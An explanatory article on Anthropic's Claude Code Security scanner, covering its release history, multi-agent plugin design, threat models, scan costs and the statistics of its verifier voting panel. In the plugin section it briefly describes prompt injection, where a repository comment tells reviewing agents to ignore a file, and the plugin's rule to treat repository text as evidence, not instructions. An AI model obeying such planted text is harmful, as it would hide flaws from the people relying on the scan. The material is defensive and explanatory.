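# How Anthropic's Claude Code Security scans code and proposes patches

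## What Claude Code Security is and what it was built to do

Claude Code Security is a tool that scans a codebase, reports security vulnerabilities and suggests patches for a person to review. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, released it on 20 February 2026 as a limited research preview for customers who applied to take part. The launch post, *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026), described it as a capability inside Claude Code on the web. Anthropic renamed the product Claude Security on 30 April 2026.

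A codebase is all the source code behind a program or a company's software. Developers keep it in one or more repositories, which store the files and a history of every change. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to do something the owner did not allow, and a patch is a set of line changes that fixes it. Developers usually submit a patch as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before anyone merges it into the project.

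Claude Code Security is part of Claude Code, a coding agent. A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps towards a goal the user sets. Claude Code began as a command-line tool. Developers use the web version in a browser, and the work happens on remote servers instead of their own machines.

Anthropic justified the release mainly by arguing that security teams have too few people to deal with the vulnerabilities they face, and that finding the subtle flaws attackers often exploit takes skilled researchers. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out AI tool that can hunt software bugs*, described Claude Code Security as the company's first product aimed at helping security teams keep up. Anthropic also argued that a model that finds flaws for defenders can find them for attackers too, so it wanted defenders to have the capability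 early. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, made the same case to Goldman. His team of about 15 researchers stress-tests the company's models and studies how people might misuse them.

That team had worked on Claude's security skills for more than a year. It entered Claude in capture-the-flag hacking competitions and ran experiments with the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory on defending critical infrastructure. It also looked for flaws in open-source software and, by Anthropic's count, found more than 500 using the model Claude Opus 4.6. CyberScoop's *Anthropic rolls out embedded security scanning for Claude* linked the product to another trend, the growth of AI-written software, and suggested that a built-in scanner could reduce the number of flaws in that software. Anthropic's post does not limit the tool to AI-written code.

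Investors took the launch as a threat to existing security companies. JFrog's shares fell nearly 25% that day, and CrowdStrike's fell about 11% on the next trading day. *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, judged the reaction excessive.

### What rule-based scanners catch and miss

Static analysis automatically checks source code without running it. Most static analysis tools use rules that describe what known kinds of flaws look like, and they flag any code that matches. This suits flaws with a recognisable form, such as exposed passwords and outdated encryption, which Anthropic gave as examples.

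Anthropic named business-logic flaws and broken access control as the kinds that rules often miss. *Use Claude Security*, Anthropic's help page for the later hosted product, gives an example of broken access control in which a user requests the address of order 123 and receives somebody else's order. Every line of the code that fetches the order may be correct, but nothing checks that the order belongs to the user. To notice this, a reviewer has to know that orders belong to particular customers and that no other part of the program tests for ownership. Similarly, a business-logic flaw may let a shop's customer redeem one voucher twice without any line of code looking dangerous, because the mistake is that the code allows something the shop didn't intend.

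A reviewer can find other flaws only by following the data flow, the path a value takes through a program. Text from a search box might pass through several files before it reaches a database query. If the program pastes that text into the query unchanged, an attacker can type database code into the box and change what the query does. This attack is called SQL injection. The box and the query can each look harmless on their own. Anthropic says Claude Code Security traces how data moves through an application and works out how its components interact, much as a human security researcher would, instead of looking for known patterns.

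Scanners also produce false positives, which are findings, or suspected vulnerabilities, that turn out not to be real. Each one takes up an analyst's time. Anthropic writes on its current product page, *Claude Security*, that pattern matching can produce many of them. CSIS points out that language models also carry a persistent risk of invented or incorrect findings because they work by probabilistic inference. To address this in the preview, Anthropic had Claude re-examine each finding and try to disprove it before a person saw it.

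Anthropic itself draws this contrast between rules and reasoning, and its launch post includes no test of Claude Code Security against any named scanner. In the documentation for its later plugin, Anthropic tells users to keep running static analysis, dependency scanning (which checks third-party packages for known flaws) and code review alongside it, because those tools supply deterministic checks. Two Claude scans of the same code can give different results, whereas a fixed rule always gives the same one.

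Expert Insights' *Claude Code's New Security Capabilities* broadly groups the preview with static analysis tools. It shares one of their limits, because source code does not show how a company has configured its servers or how its staff use them. CSIS concludes that such a tool cannot easily determine whether attackers could exploit a given flaw in a live system. Anthropic partly acknowledged this at launch by attaching a confidence rating to each finding, since this is often hard to judge from source code alone.

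### The earlier tools of August 2025

Claude Code could already look for vulnerabilities before the preview. Anthropic's *Automate security reviews with Claude Code*, published on 6 August 2025, introduced a command, /security-review, and a GitHub Action. A developer types the command in a terminal before committing code (recording a change in the repository's history). GitHub is a website that hosts repositories, and an Action is a job that it runs automatically when a chosen event occurs. This Action runs when someone opens a pull request. Claude reviews the proposed change, comments on lines with possible security problems, and recommends fixes.

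Both tools check for common security problems. Anthropic's *Automated Security Reviews in Claude Code* lists SQL injection, cross-site scripting (planting a script that runs in other users' browsers), faults in login and permission checks, insecure data handling, and known flaws in third-party packages.

Anthropic describes the command's reach more narrowly in its technical pages than in its 2025 announcement, and the narrower description is the more reliable one. In the announcement, Anthropic wrote that Claude would search "your codebase". According to Anthropic's *Claude Code Security Reviewer*, the README for the Action, the command reviews "all pending changes" and the Action analyses only the files that a pull request alters. Anthropic's current documentation for Claude Code also describes the command as checking the diff, the line-by-line difference between the old code and the new.

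Each run is a single pass over one change. Claude reads the diff, considers the change in context and writes up its findings. A filter then removes findings that are likely to be false or minor. By default, the filter drops whole classes of problem, including denial of service (overloading a system until it stops responding) and open redirects (links on a trusted site that forward the visitor elsewhere).

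Anthropic used the Action to review a feature one of its teams had built, which started a small web server meant to accept connections only from the same machine. Anthropic reported that the Action found a way for an outsider to run code on that machine through DNS rebinding, a trick that gets a browser to treat an attacker's site as a local address. The team fixed the flaw before merging the change. The new code had introduced the flaw, so a review of that code had a fair chance of catching it.

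The main addition in February 2026 was scanning the whole codebase. Such a scan can report an old flaw in a file nobody edits, which would never appear in a diff, and can follow a value through files that no recent change has touched. The July plugin can also scan a single change. Anthropic's *Claude Security*, the plugin's page, explains that the plugin still reads the rest of the repository for context when it does this, so it reads more code than it reports on. The 2025 tools remain useful for a quick check before a merge, and Anthropic still lists /security-review among Claude Code's commands.

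### Changes since the preview

Anthropic has altered the product several times in under a year, so a description from one month may be wrong for another.

| Date (2026) | What changed | Model that runs the scans |
|---|---|---|
| 20 February | Claude Code Security opens as a limited research preview | Probably Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 30 April | Anthropic renames it Claude Security and opens a public beta | Claude Opus 4.7 |
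| 22 July | Anthropic releases the Claude Security plugin in beta | Models in the user's own Claude Code account |
| 21 August | Hosted scans move to a more capable, restricted model | Claude Mythos 5 |
| 21 October | Continuous scanning begins, with automatic tracking of fixes | Claude Mythos, with other models for simpler subtasks |

The February entry for the model is an inference. Anthropic credited Opus 4.6 with the 500 open-source finds but never stated which model the preview used. Opus 4.6 is the most likely candidate because it had come out earlier that month and Graham spoke of it when he discussed the product with Goldman. CSIS attributed the 500 finds to Claude Code Security running on Opus 4.6, but the launch post supports only the claim that Anthropic's team made them using Opus 4.6.

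By April, hundreds of organisations had tried the preview, according to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026). Their feedback shifted the product's aim somewhat, because customers wanted ongoing coverage instead of one-off audits and cared most about the time from a scan to an applied fix. Anthropic responded first by adding scheduled scans.

The plugin is a separate version that runs inside the user's own Claude Code session. A guide by Build Fast with AI dates it to July. In August, Anthropic moved hosted scans to Claude Mythos, its restricted family of models with the strongest cybersecurity abilities (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Customers receive the findings but cannot prompt the model themselves.

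*Claude Security prüft Repos jetzt im Dauerlauf* (Cornelißen, 2026) dates the latest version to 21 October. According to *Claude Security can now spot vulnerabilities that reappear in code* (Pogorelec, 2026), Claude scans the chosen code once in depth and then keeps scanning changes according to their risk and complexity. It marks a finding as fixed when a patch lands and reopens it if the flaw returns. Projects from before the update still run the old way unless their owners migrate them, so the hosted product now exists in two versions.

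### What is known about its internals

Anthropic published little about how the preview worked internally. The evidence comes from the February announcement and the documentation for the plugin and the later hosted product.

Only the February announcement describes the preview directly. Claude reads the code, re-examines its own findings, and rates each for severity (how much harm the flaw could do) and confidence (how likely it is to be real). The findings that pass this review appear in a dashboard with suggested patches. The announcement is a short product introduction, and it does not specify how many stages the "multi-stage" verification had, what instructions Claude received, or how the tool divided up a large codebase.

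The hosted product's documentation is fuller and covers the preview's direct successor, but the current help page describes the October version. That version runs on different models and relies heavily on a threat model, which is a written account of who might attack a system, what they can reach and which risks the owner accepts. The February post does not mention threat models. Anthropic also promised a confidence rating for every finding in February, but the help page's list of what a finding contains does not include one.

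Anthropic has published the most detail about the plugin, including its source code. It calls the plugin a separate feature "based on the same technology" as Claude Security, so the plugin is good evidence of how Anthropic builds this type of scanner, but weaker evidence of what ran on its servers five months earlier. The plugin also keeps changing. An earlier version of its documentation, *Scan your codebase for vulnerabilities*, listed building a threat model as one of the steps of a scan. The current summary describes a default scan as mapping the code's architecture, hunting for vulnerabilities and reviewing the findings. Drafting a threat model is now a separate command.

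Anthropic's April announcement listed what it had added since the preview: scheduled scans, scans of a single directory, dismissal of findings with a documented reason, export to files, and automatic messages to tools such as Slack and Jira. Customers in February presumably had none of these. The list includes no new method of finding or verifying vulnerabilities, which suggests the basic design carried over from the preview, although Anthropic may have changed the internals without announcing it.

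## How the scan reads a codebase

A scan starts from a set of source files and produces candidate findings for Claude to re-examine. Anthropic gave only an outline of this process in February, so the steps described here are based on the plugin's documentation and source code. The preview may have divided the work differently.

### Choosing what to scan

Anthropic did not explain in February how preview customers connected their code. In the April beta, according to Anthropic, users picked one repository and could narrow the scan to a directory or a branch (a separate line of work inside a repository). Classmethod's *I tried doing vulnerability scanning, detection, and remediation all in one go* (2026) describes a trial in May in which the writer installed Anthropic's GitHub app, gave it access to a repository, and then chose the branch, folders and effort level on a web page.

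The hosted product now groups up to eight repositories into a project, and the team sets the branch and folders for each repository. Claude reaches GitHub repositories through the app. For other hosts, such as GitLab, Azure DevOps and Bitbucket, the team enters the repository's address and an access token, which works like a password for software. A team can also mark a repository as context only, which means Claude reads it during scans but reports no findings in it. This could suit a shared library that another team maintains.

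The plugin needs no such connection because it reads the folder in which the user started Claude Code. It looks over the repository, then offers to scan all of it or a specific area, such as the login code. The July version shows a file count and relative cost beside each option. If the user answers "I don't know", the plugin suggests a default suited to the repository's size. The scan doesn't start until the user confirms.

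Plugin users can also limit a scan to a branch's changes, a pull request or a single commit. These scans require Git, a version control system, and cover only committed edits. A full scan reads the files as they are on disk, including uncommitted changes, and doesn't require version control.

### How the plugin divides the work

The plugin splits a scan among many agents. Each agent is a separate run of a Claude model with its own instructions, tools and share of the code. An ordinary script starts the agents and collects their results. Oleksii Nikiforov, who read the plugin's source and described it on nikiforovall.blog, counted seven types of agent and six phases. In version 0.10.0, an early release, the first four phases produce candidate findings and the last two check them.

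In the first phase, an agent called the cartographer maps the repository by dividing it into components, such as checkout and customer accounts. It can list, search and read files but cannot run commands. Every top-level folder must either be included in the scan or have a stated reason for being left out, so the scan should not skip any code without a record.

In the second phase, an agent writes a small threat model for each component. It lists the entry points for outside data and the sinks, which are sensitive operations that the data might reach, such as a database query. The agent also marks trust boundaries, where data from an untrusted source passes into code that relies on it. Finally, it names the files that the next agents must read in full.

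In the third phase, researcher agents look for flaws. Each one examines a single component for one of four groups of flaws: injection and input, authentication and access, memory and unsafe code, or cryptography and secrets. The script drops the memory group for components written entirely in memory-safe languages such as Python, which prevent most memory errors. A Python repository with ten components would therefore get 30 researchers at the default effort. A fourth phase then checks whatever this grid of components and flaw groups did not cover. For a small area or a short diff, the script replaces the grid with one researcher.

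A researcher tracing data across files often needs to look things up, such as every place that calls a certain function. It can pass these lookups to an explorer, a read-only agent. The explorer and the cartographer run on Sonnet, a cheaper Claude model, while the researchers use whichever model the user has chosen for the session.

Researchers can run shell commands, but their instructions forbid them to build or run the project. Nikiforov points out that the researchers are told no technical barrier enforces this rule. They therefore look for flaws by reading the code, and argue from it that an attack would work instead of launching the attack to find out.

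The agents may also read text that could misdirect them, such as a comment telling reviewers to ignore a file, and a model might obey it. The plugin puts repository text between labelled markers and reminds each agent to treat it as evidence, not as instructions. Anthropic warned in July that this is no defence against a hostile repository and advised users to scan unfamiliar code in a sandbox, which restricts what the session can reach on the computer and network.

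These phases may have changed since July. Anthropic's current documentation no longer includes threat modelling as a step, but the plugin's page still includes it for every component. The mapping, the hunt and the later review appear in both.

### Following an order number through three files

An invented online shop shows what the researchers have to notice. A customer views an order by sending the request `GET /orders/123`, where GET is the web's standard request for fetching something and 123 is the order number. The first file defines the endpoint, which is the address that receives the request:

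```js
// routes/orders.js
router.get("/orders/:id", requireLogin, async (req, res) => {
  const order = await findOrder(req.params.id);
  res.json(order);
});
```

The second file checks that the visitor has logged in:

```js
// middleware/auth.js
function requireLogin(req, res, next) {
  if (!req.session.customerId) return res.status(401).end();
  next();
}
```

The third fetches the order from the database:

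```js
// db/orders.js
async function findOrder(id) {
  const result = await db.query(
    "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = $1", [id]);
  return result.rows[0];
}
```

Suppose customer 7 owns order 122. She changes the order number in her browser's address bar to 123, which belongs to customer 8. `requireLogin` finds a customer number in her session and lets the request through. The route passes `123` from the address to `findOrder`, which puts it into the query. The database returns the matching row, with customer 8's name and home address, and the route sends the row to customer 7. The code never compares the customer number in her session with the owner's number in the row.

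A rule that flags dangerous calls would match nothing here. The usual SQL injection rule flags request text that a program pastes directly into a query, but this program passes the order number separately, through the placeholder `$1`, so the database treats it only as a value. A more advanced rule might trace the number from the request to the query, but it would treat the placeholder as safe and stop there. A rule for missing logins would find `requireLogin` where it belongs.

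Someone could write a rule for this shop requiring an ownership check in every query on the `orders` table, but they would first have to know that orders are private to each customer. The rule would also flag legitimate code, such as a page where support staff look up any order.

The flaw is a missing ownership check, so a reviewer cannot prove it from one file. The check might be in another function that runs before the route, or in the database, since some databases can restrict each user to certain rows. A careful reviewer would search the repository for every use of the owner's number and look at similar endpoints. If the code for cancelling an order compares the two customer numbers, the shop almost certainly meant orders to be private, and the missing check is a mistake.

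In the plugin, the researcher assigned to authentication and access in the orders component would do this work. Its candidate finding would cite the route, the login check and the query, because none of them shows the flaw alone.

### The kinds of vulnerability it looks for

In October, Anthropic's help page for the hosted product listed eight example categories of finding, the same eight that Classmethod had recorded in May. Anthropic has since removed the list, though each finding still has a category.

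| Category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Injection: SQL, command, code, cross-site scripting | Text from a user changes a database query, or runs as a system command, as program code or as a script in someone else's browser. |
| Injection: XXE, ReDoS | A crafted XML file makes the program reveal private files, or crafted text makes a search pattern run so long that the program stalls. |
| Path and network | A user's input opens a file outside the permitted folder, sends the server to an internal address, or forwards a visitor to another site. |
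| Authentication and access | Someone gets past the login, gains extra rights or opens another person's records. Other cases include a malicious site acting in a logged-in user's name and simultaneous requests slipping past a check. |
| Memory safety | The program writes past the space it reserved, lets a number overflow its maximum, or uses memory it has already released. Most cases are in C, C++ and the "unsafe" parts of Rust. |
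| Cryptography | Response times give away a secret, an attacker chooses how the server checks a login token, or the program relies on outdated methods such as MD5. |
| Deserialization | The program rebuilds objects from data an attacker supplied and lets that data decide which kinds of object to create. This often lets the attacker run code. |
| Protocol and encoding | Two parts of a system interpret the same message differently, or a program trusts the length that a message gives for itself. |

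The orders flaw belongs under authentication and access. Security researchers call it an insecure direct object reference (IDOR) or broken object-level authorization (BOLA).

The list has no entry for business-logic flaws. A flaw that lets a customer redeem a shop voucher twice might fall under the access category if two simultaneous requests cause it, but no category clearly fits if the shop never records that the customer has used the voucher. Anthropic presented the eight categories as examples, so a scan can presumably report flaws outside them.

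### Threat models as input

The shop's three files do not show whether its server is open to the internet or only to staff on an office network. A threat model can include this information, and in the October version of the hosted product, Claude uses the threat model to decide what to flag and how severe to rate each finding.

Claude drafts the hosted threat model from the code when a team creates a project. Anthropic says this draft can miss how the team's company deploys the code and which risks it has accepted. The team can edit the draft and add documents, such as a description of the system's architecture. If a finding describes an attack that could not happen in the company's environment, someone can explain why in the project's chat and ask Claude to update the threat model.

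Pogorelec quotes one customer, Vanta's director of security Nathan Hunstad, who said the findings matched his team's priorities after they added their own risk policy to the threat model, with a focus on what outsiders can reach. Hunstad gave no figures, so the quote does not show how many findings changed or whether the policy hid any real flaws.

The plugin accepts the same kind of information in several ways. A user can type notes or name up to ten files in the folder. A separate command drafts a threat model from the code, any earlier scan report and the user's answers to questions about the system. With permission, Claude can also consult outside services through the user's connectors, though Anthropic cautions that text from those services can mislead it. Scans also use information about trusted users and intended behaviour from a project's README and SECURITY.md files, so an outdated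 README can affect a scan even if nobody mentions it.

Anthropic warns plugin users that a wrong statement in the threat model can hide a vulnerability. In the invented shop, the threat model might state that only support staff can reach the orders endpoint. That may have been true until the shop launched a mobile app that uses the same endpoint. Claude would then have good reason to treat access to any order as intended, and might drop a correct finding. The mistake would be hard to spot from the report, because readers can't tell a finding that Claude rejected on these grounds from a flaw that never existed.

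### The baseline scan and the scans that follow

Since 21 October, hosted projects have started with a deep baseline scan. Claude reads the code, writes the threat model and then searches everything the team put in scope. Anthropic says this may take minutes or hours, depending on repository size.

Scanning several repositories together matters when a company splits an application across them. If the shop kept its public website in one repository and its order service in another, a scan of the order service alone could not show whether the website checks ownership before it asks for an order. With both in one project, Claude can follow the request from one to the other. Anthropic says Claude can also read the Git history, so it might find the commit that removed a check.

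The timing of later scans depends on the risk and complexity of new commits, not on a fixed schedule. Claude may choose an incremental scan or another full scan, depending on the project's settings and scope and the time since the last scan. An activity page shows the team which kind of scan ran and which changes it covered.

The choice matters because the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. Deleting the one line in `requireLogin` that rejects visitors who have not logged in would let anyone reach every endpoint that relies on the function. A scan that read only the changed file could report the missing check but not which data it exposed. Anthropic does not explain how Claude measures risk or complexity, so a customer cannot predict whether a commit will trigger a deep scan.

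The April hosted version, which offered manual and scheduled scans, ran alongside the new one for about a month. Anthropic retired it on 23 November 2026 and moved most of its projects to the new version.

### Why two scans can differ

Anthropic says scans of the same code can differ because the agent adapts its analysis to each run. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, and early choices in a scan affect later ones. An agent that opens `db/orders.js` first may go on to examine who owns each order, while one that starts with the login code may accept the check it finds there and move on.

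A scan that reports nothing is therefore weak evidence that the code is safe. Likewise, a flaw missing from the second report has not necessarily been fixed. Anthropic tells plugin users to run scans regularly, and to scan again or at higher effort if a large repository yields fewer findings than they expected. The documentation gives no figure for how much the findings from two scans usually overlap, so users cannot tell how many repeats would be enough.

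For large repositories, Anthropic recommends that users of the hosted product select particular folders and exclude those the team does not need covered. Claude can still read the rest for context. Anthropic advises plugin users to scan one area at a time, and the report then states what the scan did and did not examine.

The early plugin's design suggests one reason for this advice. At the default effort, version 0.10.0 divided a repository of any size into at most 12 components, so each researcher working on a very large repository would have far more code to cover and more chances to miss something. Narrowing the scope reduces the amount of code each researcher has to cover.

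### Scan effort and measured cost

The plugin's current documentation lists three effort levels. Findings go through the same independent verification at each level, so the setting mainly changes how thoroughly the agents search. In version 0.10.0, the levels corresponded to specific numbers, which may differ in the current version.

| Effort | What the current documentation promises | Most components (v0.10.0) | Researchers per component and flaw group (v0.10.0) | Extra sweeps (v0.10.0) |
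|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A quick first look, without the architecture map | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Medium | The default | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| High | More hunting in the same code | 24 | 2 | 2 |

By these limits, a medium scan could use up to 48 researchers in the main hunt and a high scan up to 192. The early version had a fourth level, max, which searched as widely as high but checked the findings more. The current documentation no longer lists max for codebase scans. For scans of code changes, Anthropic offers a more thorough option that costs several times as much as high effort and also reports flaws that predate the change.

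The cost of a scan depends on the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It rises with the size of the repository, the effort level and the price of the model. Anthropic publishes no typical cost for either version. Both detailed user trials come from Classmethod, a Japanese company that resells Anthropic's products.

In the May trial of the hosted product, Classmethod scanned one file of a few hundred lines. The scan finished within five minutes and used $7.50 in credits, though the account needed at least $600 of unspent budget as a reserve before the scan would start. The writer had deliberately made the test application vulnerable, which gave Claude many findings to check and may have raised the cost for so little code. The scan ran on Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic has since replaced for hosted scans.

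In *I tried the new Claude Code feature, the locally self-contained vulnerability scanner*, Ikeda (2026) describes using the plugin to scan a personal project on a premium Team seat. The first attempt used up the five-hour usage allowance in about 40 minutes, and the second and third each ran out after about 15 minutes. The scan finished only on the fifth attempt, after Ikeda had also reached the weekly limit for the Fable 5 model and switched to Opus 4.8.

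Part of this was avoidable. Ikeda had cleared the session between the early attempts, which discarded completed work and, by Ikeda's estimate, wasted ten hours. Ikeda had also accidentally left an expensive model selected. The scan of a second project, an unfinished web application, hit the limit once and then completed. The trial shows that a full scan of a personal project can exhaust a paid plan's allowance, but Ikeda does not give the size of either project or the number of tokens used, so readers cannot calculate a cost per line of code.

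The plugin can now resume a stopped scan from the same session if the user hasn't changed the code or the scan's results folder. Ikeda concluded that full scans are best saved for important moments, such as before a release, and expected scans of only the changed code to use fewer tokens.

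## How findings are checked before anyone sees them

Many of a scan's candidate findings will be wrong. An agent may have missed a check in another file or misjudged which values an attacker controls. To catch these errors, the preview used the "multi-stage verification" that Anthropic announced in February, in which Claude tried to prove or disprove each of its own findings.

Anthropic did not disclose the number of stages, the share of candidates that Claude rejected, or whether the run of Claude that reported a finding also checked it or a fresh run did. It also did not estimate how many real vulnerabilities the check discarded, which matters because a filter can avoid false positives by rejecting almost everything.

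Anthropic's later descriptions of the hosted product add little detail. In April, Anthropic wrote that its pipeline "independently examines each finding" and that this reduces false positives, but it gave no numbers. The current product page calls the process "adversarial verification". Only the plugin shows how Anthropic built such a check.

### How the plugin's panel votes

The voting rules are best documented for version 0.10.0, the plugin's July release. Oleksii Nikiforov quotes the vote-counting code on nikiforovall.blog, and a MarkTechPost article republished by gmagazine describes the same rules. Anthropic's own material supports the outline. Anthropic promises in the instructions shipped with the plugin that an "independent verifier panel" challenges every reported finding, and states on the plugin's page that code counts the votes.

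Each candidate goes to three verifiers, new agents that took no part in the search. One focuses on whether an attacker can reach the flawed code, another on the impact of a successful attack, and the third on existing defences that would stop it. Without seeing the others' votes, each verifier judges the candidate a true or false positive and names the file and line on which it based that verdict.

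A verifier's instructions are to assume that each finding is a false positive and to accept it only after confirming a complete attack path: data that an attacker controls, a dangerous operation that the data reaches, and no effective protection in between. The verifier must cite a line of code for each part. The instructions also warn against rejecting a real flaw because of a defence that doesn't exist. The verifier receives the researcher's evidence and severity rating labelled as claims to check.

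An ordinary script then counts the votes and keeps the candidate if at least two of the three verifiers accepted it. If any verifier fails to return a verdict, the script drops the candidate and logs its ID, even if the other two accepted it. The confidence label can be high only if the vote is unanimous, and a split vote limits it to medium.

The plugin appears to count the votes twice. The code Nikiforov quotes is in the JavaScript that runs the scan, while gmagazine describes a tally in the Python program that writes the report. That program marks the whole report as verified only if the voting record shows that the panel ran for every finding.

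Build Fast with AI considers this design the main reason to trust the plugin's output. The code prevents a model from misreporting or overruling the panel's vote, but it can't ensure that the vote is correct. "Verified" means that the panel voted on every finding, so a verified report may still contain false findings.

For the missing ownership check in the invented shop, the reachability verifier would confirm that any logged-in customer can send `GET /orders/123`. The impact verifier would find that the response includes another customer's name and home address. The defences verifier would look for protection that the researcher had missed, such as a database rule hiding other customers' rows.

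If such a rule exists in a setup file that only the defences verifier opens, that verifier would vote to reject, the other two would vote to accept, and a false finding would enter the report with medium confidence. The instructions should prevent this, since they require every verifier to confirm that nothing blocks the attack. But when each verifier has a speciality and the majority decides, the one that examined the decisive question most closely can be outvoted.

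Version 0.10.0 added two checks at its max effort level. Findings that had only two votes went to a new panel. Another agent then looked for the strongest reason to reject each remaining finding.

Anthropic has changed the plugin since. In its documentation, which now refers to version 0.13.1, Anthropic still says that independent verifiers analyse every finding before it appears in a report, but not how many verifiers there are or how many must agree. The two-of-three rule is well supported for July but may no longer apply.

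### What three votes are worth

Anthropic has not published how often its verifiers are right, so this example of how much a panel can help uses invented numbers. Suppose a scan produces 1,000 candidates, of which 300 are real, and each verifier accepts a real vulnerability with probability 0.9 and a false one with probability 0.2.

A single verifier would accept 270 real candidates and 140 false ones, so 66% of the 410 reported findings would be real. Statisticians call this share the precision.

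Now let three verifiers vote independently, with two votes needed to keep a candidate. If each accepts with probability *p*, all three accept with probability *p*³, and exactly two accept with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). Added together, these give:

3*p*² − 2*p*³

The panel accepts a real vulnerability (*p* = 0.9) with probability 0.972 and a false one (*p* = 0.2) with probability 0.104. It would keep about 292 real candidates and 73 false ones, which raises precision to 80%. It would lose only 8 real vulnerabilities, compared with 30 for the single verifier.

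With these figures, 97.5% of unanimous findings would be real, compared with only 52% of those with exactly two votes, which is a good reason to cap the confidence assigned to split decisions.

Precision also depends on what share of the candidates reaching the panel are real. If only 10% were real, precision with the same three verifiers would be 51%. A team that has already fixed most of its flaws could therefore get a report with a higher share of false positives, even though the verifiers were as accurate as before.

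The improvement from 66% to 80% relies on the verifiers making their mistakes independently. If all three always reach the same verdict, the second and third votes add nothing and precision returns to 66%. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves more generally that as the correlation between models approaches one, even an unlimited number of them does no better than a single model. Identical verdicts would also make the voting rule misleading, because every accepted finding would be unanimous and could carry high confidence.

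### Whether the verifiers make the same mistakes

In version 0.10.0, the researcher that reported a finding and the three verifiers that checked it all ran on the model the user had chosen for the session. The verifiers had separate contexts and answered different questions, so some of their errors should differ. But if the model misunderstands how a web framework enforces permissions, all three may make the same mistake. Bad information in the repository, such as an outdated README, can also mislead all three.

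Anthropic has not published how often its verifiers err together, but researchers have measured this for other panels of models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. Kohli then compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people on each pair. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

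A standard formula turns this correlation into an effective number of independent votes, where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation:

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

By this formula, Kohli's nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Three judges with the same correlation would be worth about 1.7.

The invented example can include the same correlation if its three verifiers share a single verdict 39% of the time and otherwise vote independently.

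| Panel | Real candidates kept (of 300) | False candidates kept (of 700) | Precision | Precision of unanimous findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 270 | 140 | 66% | Not applicable |
| Three, independent | 292 | 73 | 80% | 97.5% |
| Three, correlation 0.39 | 283 | 99 | 74% | 80% |
| Three, identical errors | 270 | 140 | 66% | 66% |

A moderate correlation removes a little under half of the gain in precision. It reduces the reliability of unanimous findings more, and those are the ones readers have most reason to trust. In Kohli's experiment, when all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

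Three runs of one Claude model could be more alike than the members of Kohli's panel. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are more correlated when the models share a developer or base architecture, and when they are individually accurate. Models from different sources can also make the same mistakes. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

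There is also evidence that running one model several times can help correct its mistakes. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an experiment in which a majority vote over several attempts raised accuracy on school maths problems by 17.9 percentage points. This works when a mistake made in one attempt isn't repeated in the next. The paper also cites evidence that voting helps less as individual attempts become more accurate.

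If one verifier doesn't open the right file during a security review, the other two may well catch the mistake. But another copy of the model will probably repeat an error such as wrongly treating a certain function as making user input safe. The panel's value depends on which kind of mistake is more common when checking vulnerability reports, and results from sentence pairs, law exams and maths problems cannot establish that.

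### How well models check vulnerability reports

The most direct evidence comes from Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*. They ran 24 combinations of model and agent software twice each on a production codebase whose vulnerabilities were not yet public. They used DeepSec, an open-source scanner, not Claude Security. Each model searched for flaws and then re-checked its own findings in a separate session.

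The models explicitly rejected 1,232 reports in these checks, and a later review judged 680 of them, or 55%, to be real. Many of the rejected reports were duplicates of flaws that the same model had kept elsewhere, so rejecting them lost nothing. After merging the duplicates, the researchers counted 3,979 confirmed flaws kept and 455 lost, which means the self-check discarded about a tenth of the real flaws. These totals count a flaw once for each model that found it.

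The self-check also let false reports through. The later review did not confirm between 5.5% and 34.5% of the security findings each model kept. For the three Claude Opus models in the study, the share was between 12% and 20%. These figures come from one model checking itself once, without a panel, so Claude Security's results could be better or worse. They show that a second look by the same model can leave many errors in place and discard reports of real flaws. Galea Curmi and Wilde therefore treat the self-check as a filter, not as independent proof.

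*Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) warns that the report of a finding may bias a model judging it, and that invented details are hard to spot without checking them against the repository. The plugin's labels and required line citations address this by sending each verifier back to the code. According to *Sifting the Noise* (2026), a plain language model cannot actively navigate a codebase with many files to verify its own output. The plugin's verifiers can navigate the code themselves and delegate searches to a read-only explorer.

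The plugin now has a triage command that checks a list of findings from an earlier scan or another scanner. Anthropic warns that the command is more likely to reject a real finding if the list describes it in only a few words. The command puts rejected findings under "Not validated", with advice to check them. In an ordinary scan, rejected candidates don't appear among the report's findings, so users have less chance to notice that a real flaw was rejected.

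### Reading the code or running the attack

A model can infer from the source code that an attack would work, or it can test the attack on a running copy of the program. Security researchers call a working demonstration of an attack a proof of concept. In the invented shop, an agent would start the application with test data, log in as customer 7 and request order 123. If the application returned customer 8's address, the test would confirm the flaw in that setup, regardless of any assumptions in the model's analysis of the code.

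The plugin's verifiers only read code, and Nikiforov found that their prompts forbid them to build, test or execute anything. Similarly, in the older /security-review command, a separate sub-task assesses each candidate finding by reading the code, and the command discards any that score below 8 for confidence. Nikiforov argues that a checker able to run code would try to reproduce the flaw, use up its context (the limited amount of text a model can work with at once) and time out. Running the program would also add risk, since the plugin does not isolate a session from the user's computer.

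The hosted product also seems to rely on reading code. Anthropic's help page lists the evidence for a finding as the files and line ranges Claude cites and an explanation of how the attack would work, with no field for the output of a successful attack. Anthropic's reason for adding confidence ratings to the preview also suggests Claude was judging from the source code alone. The product could run attacks without showing the results, but Anthropic has published nothing to suggest it does.

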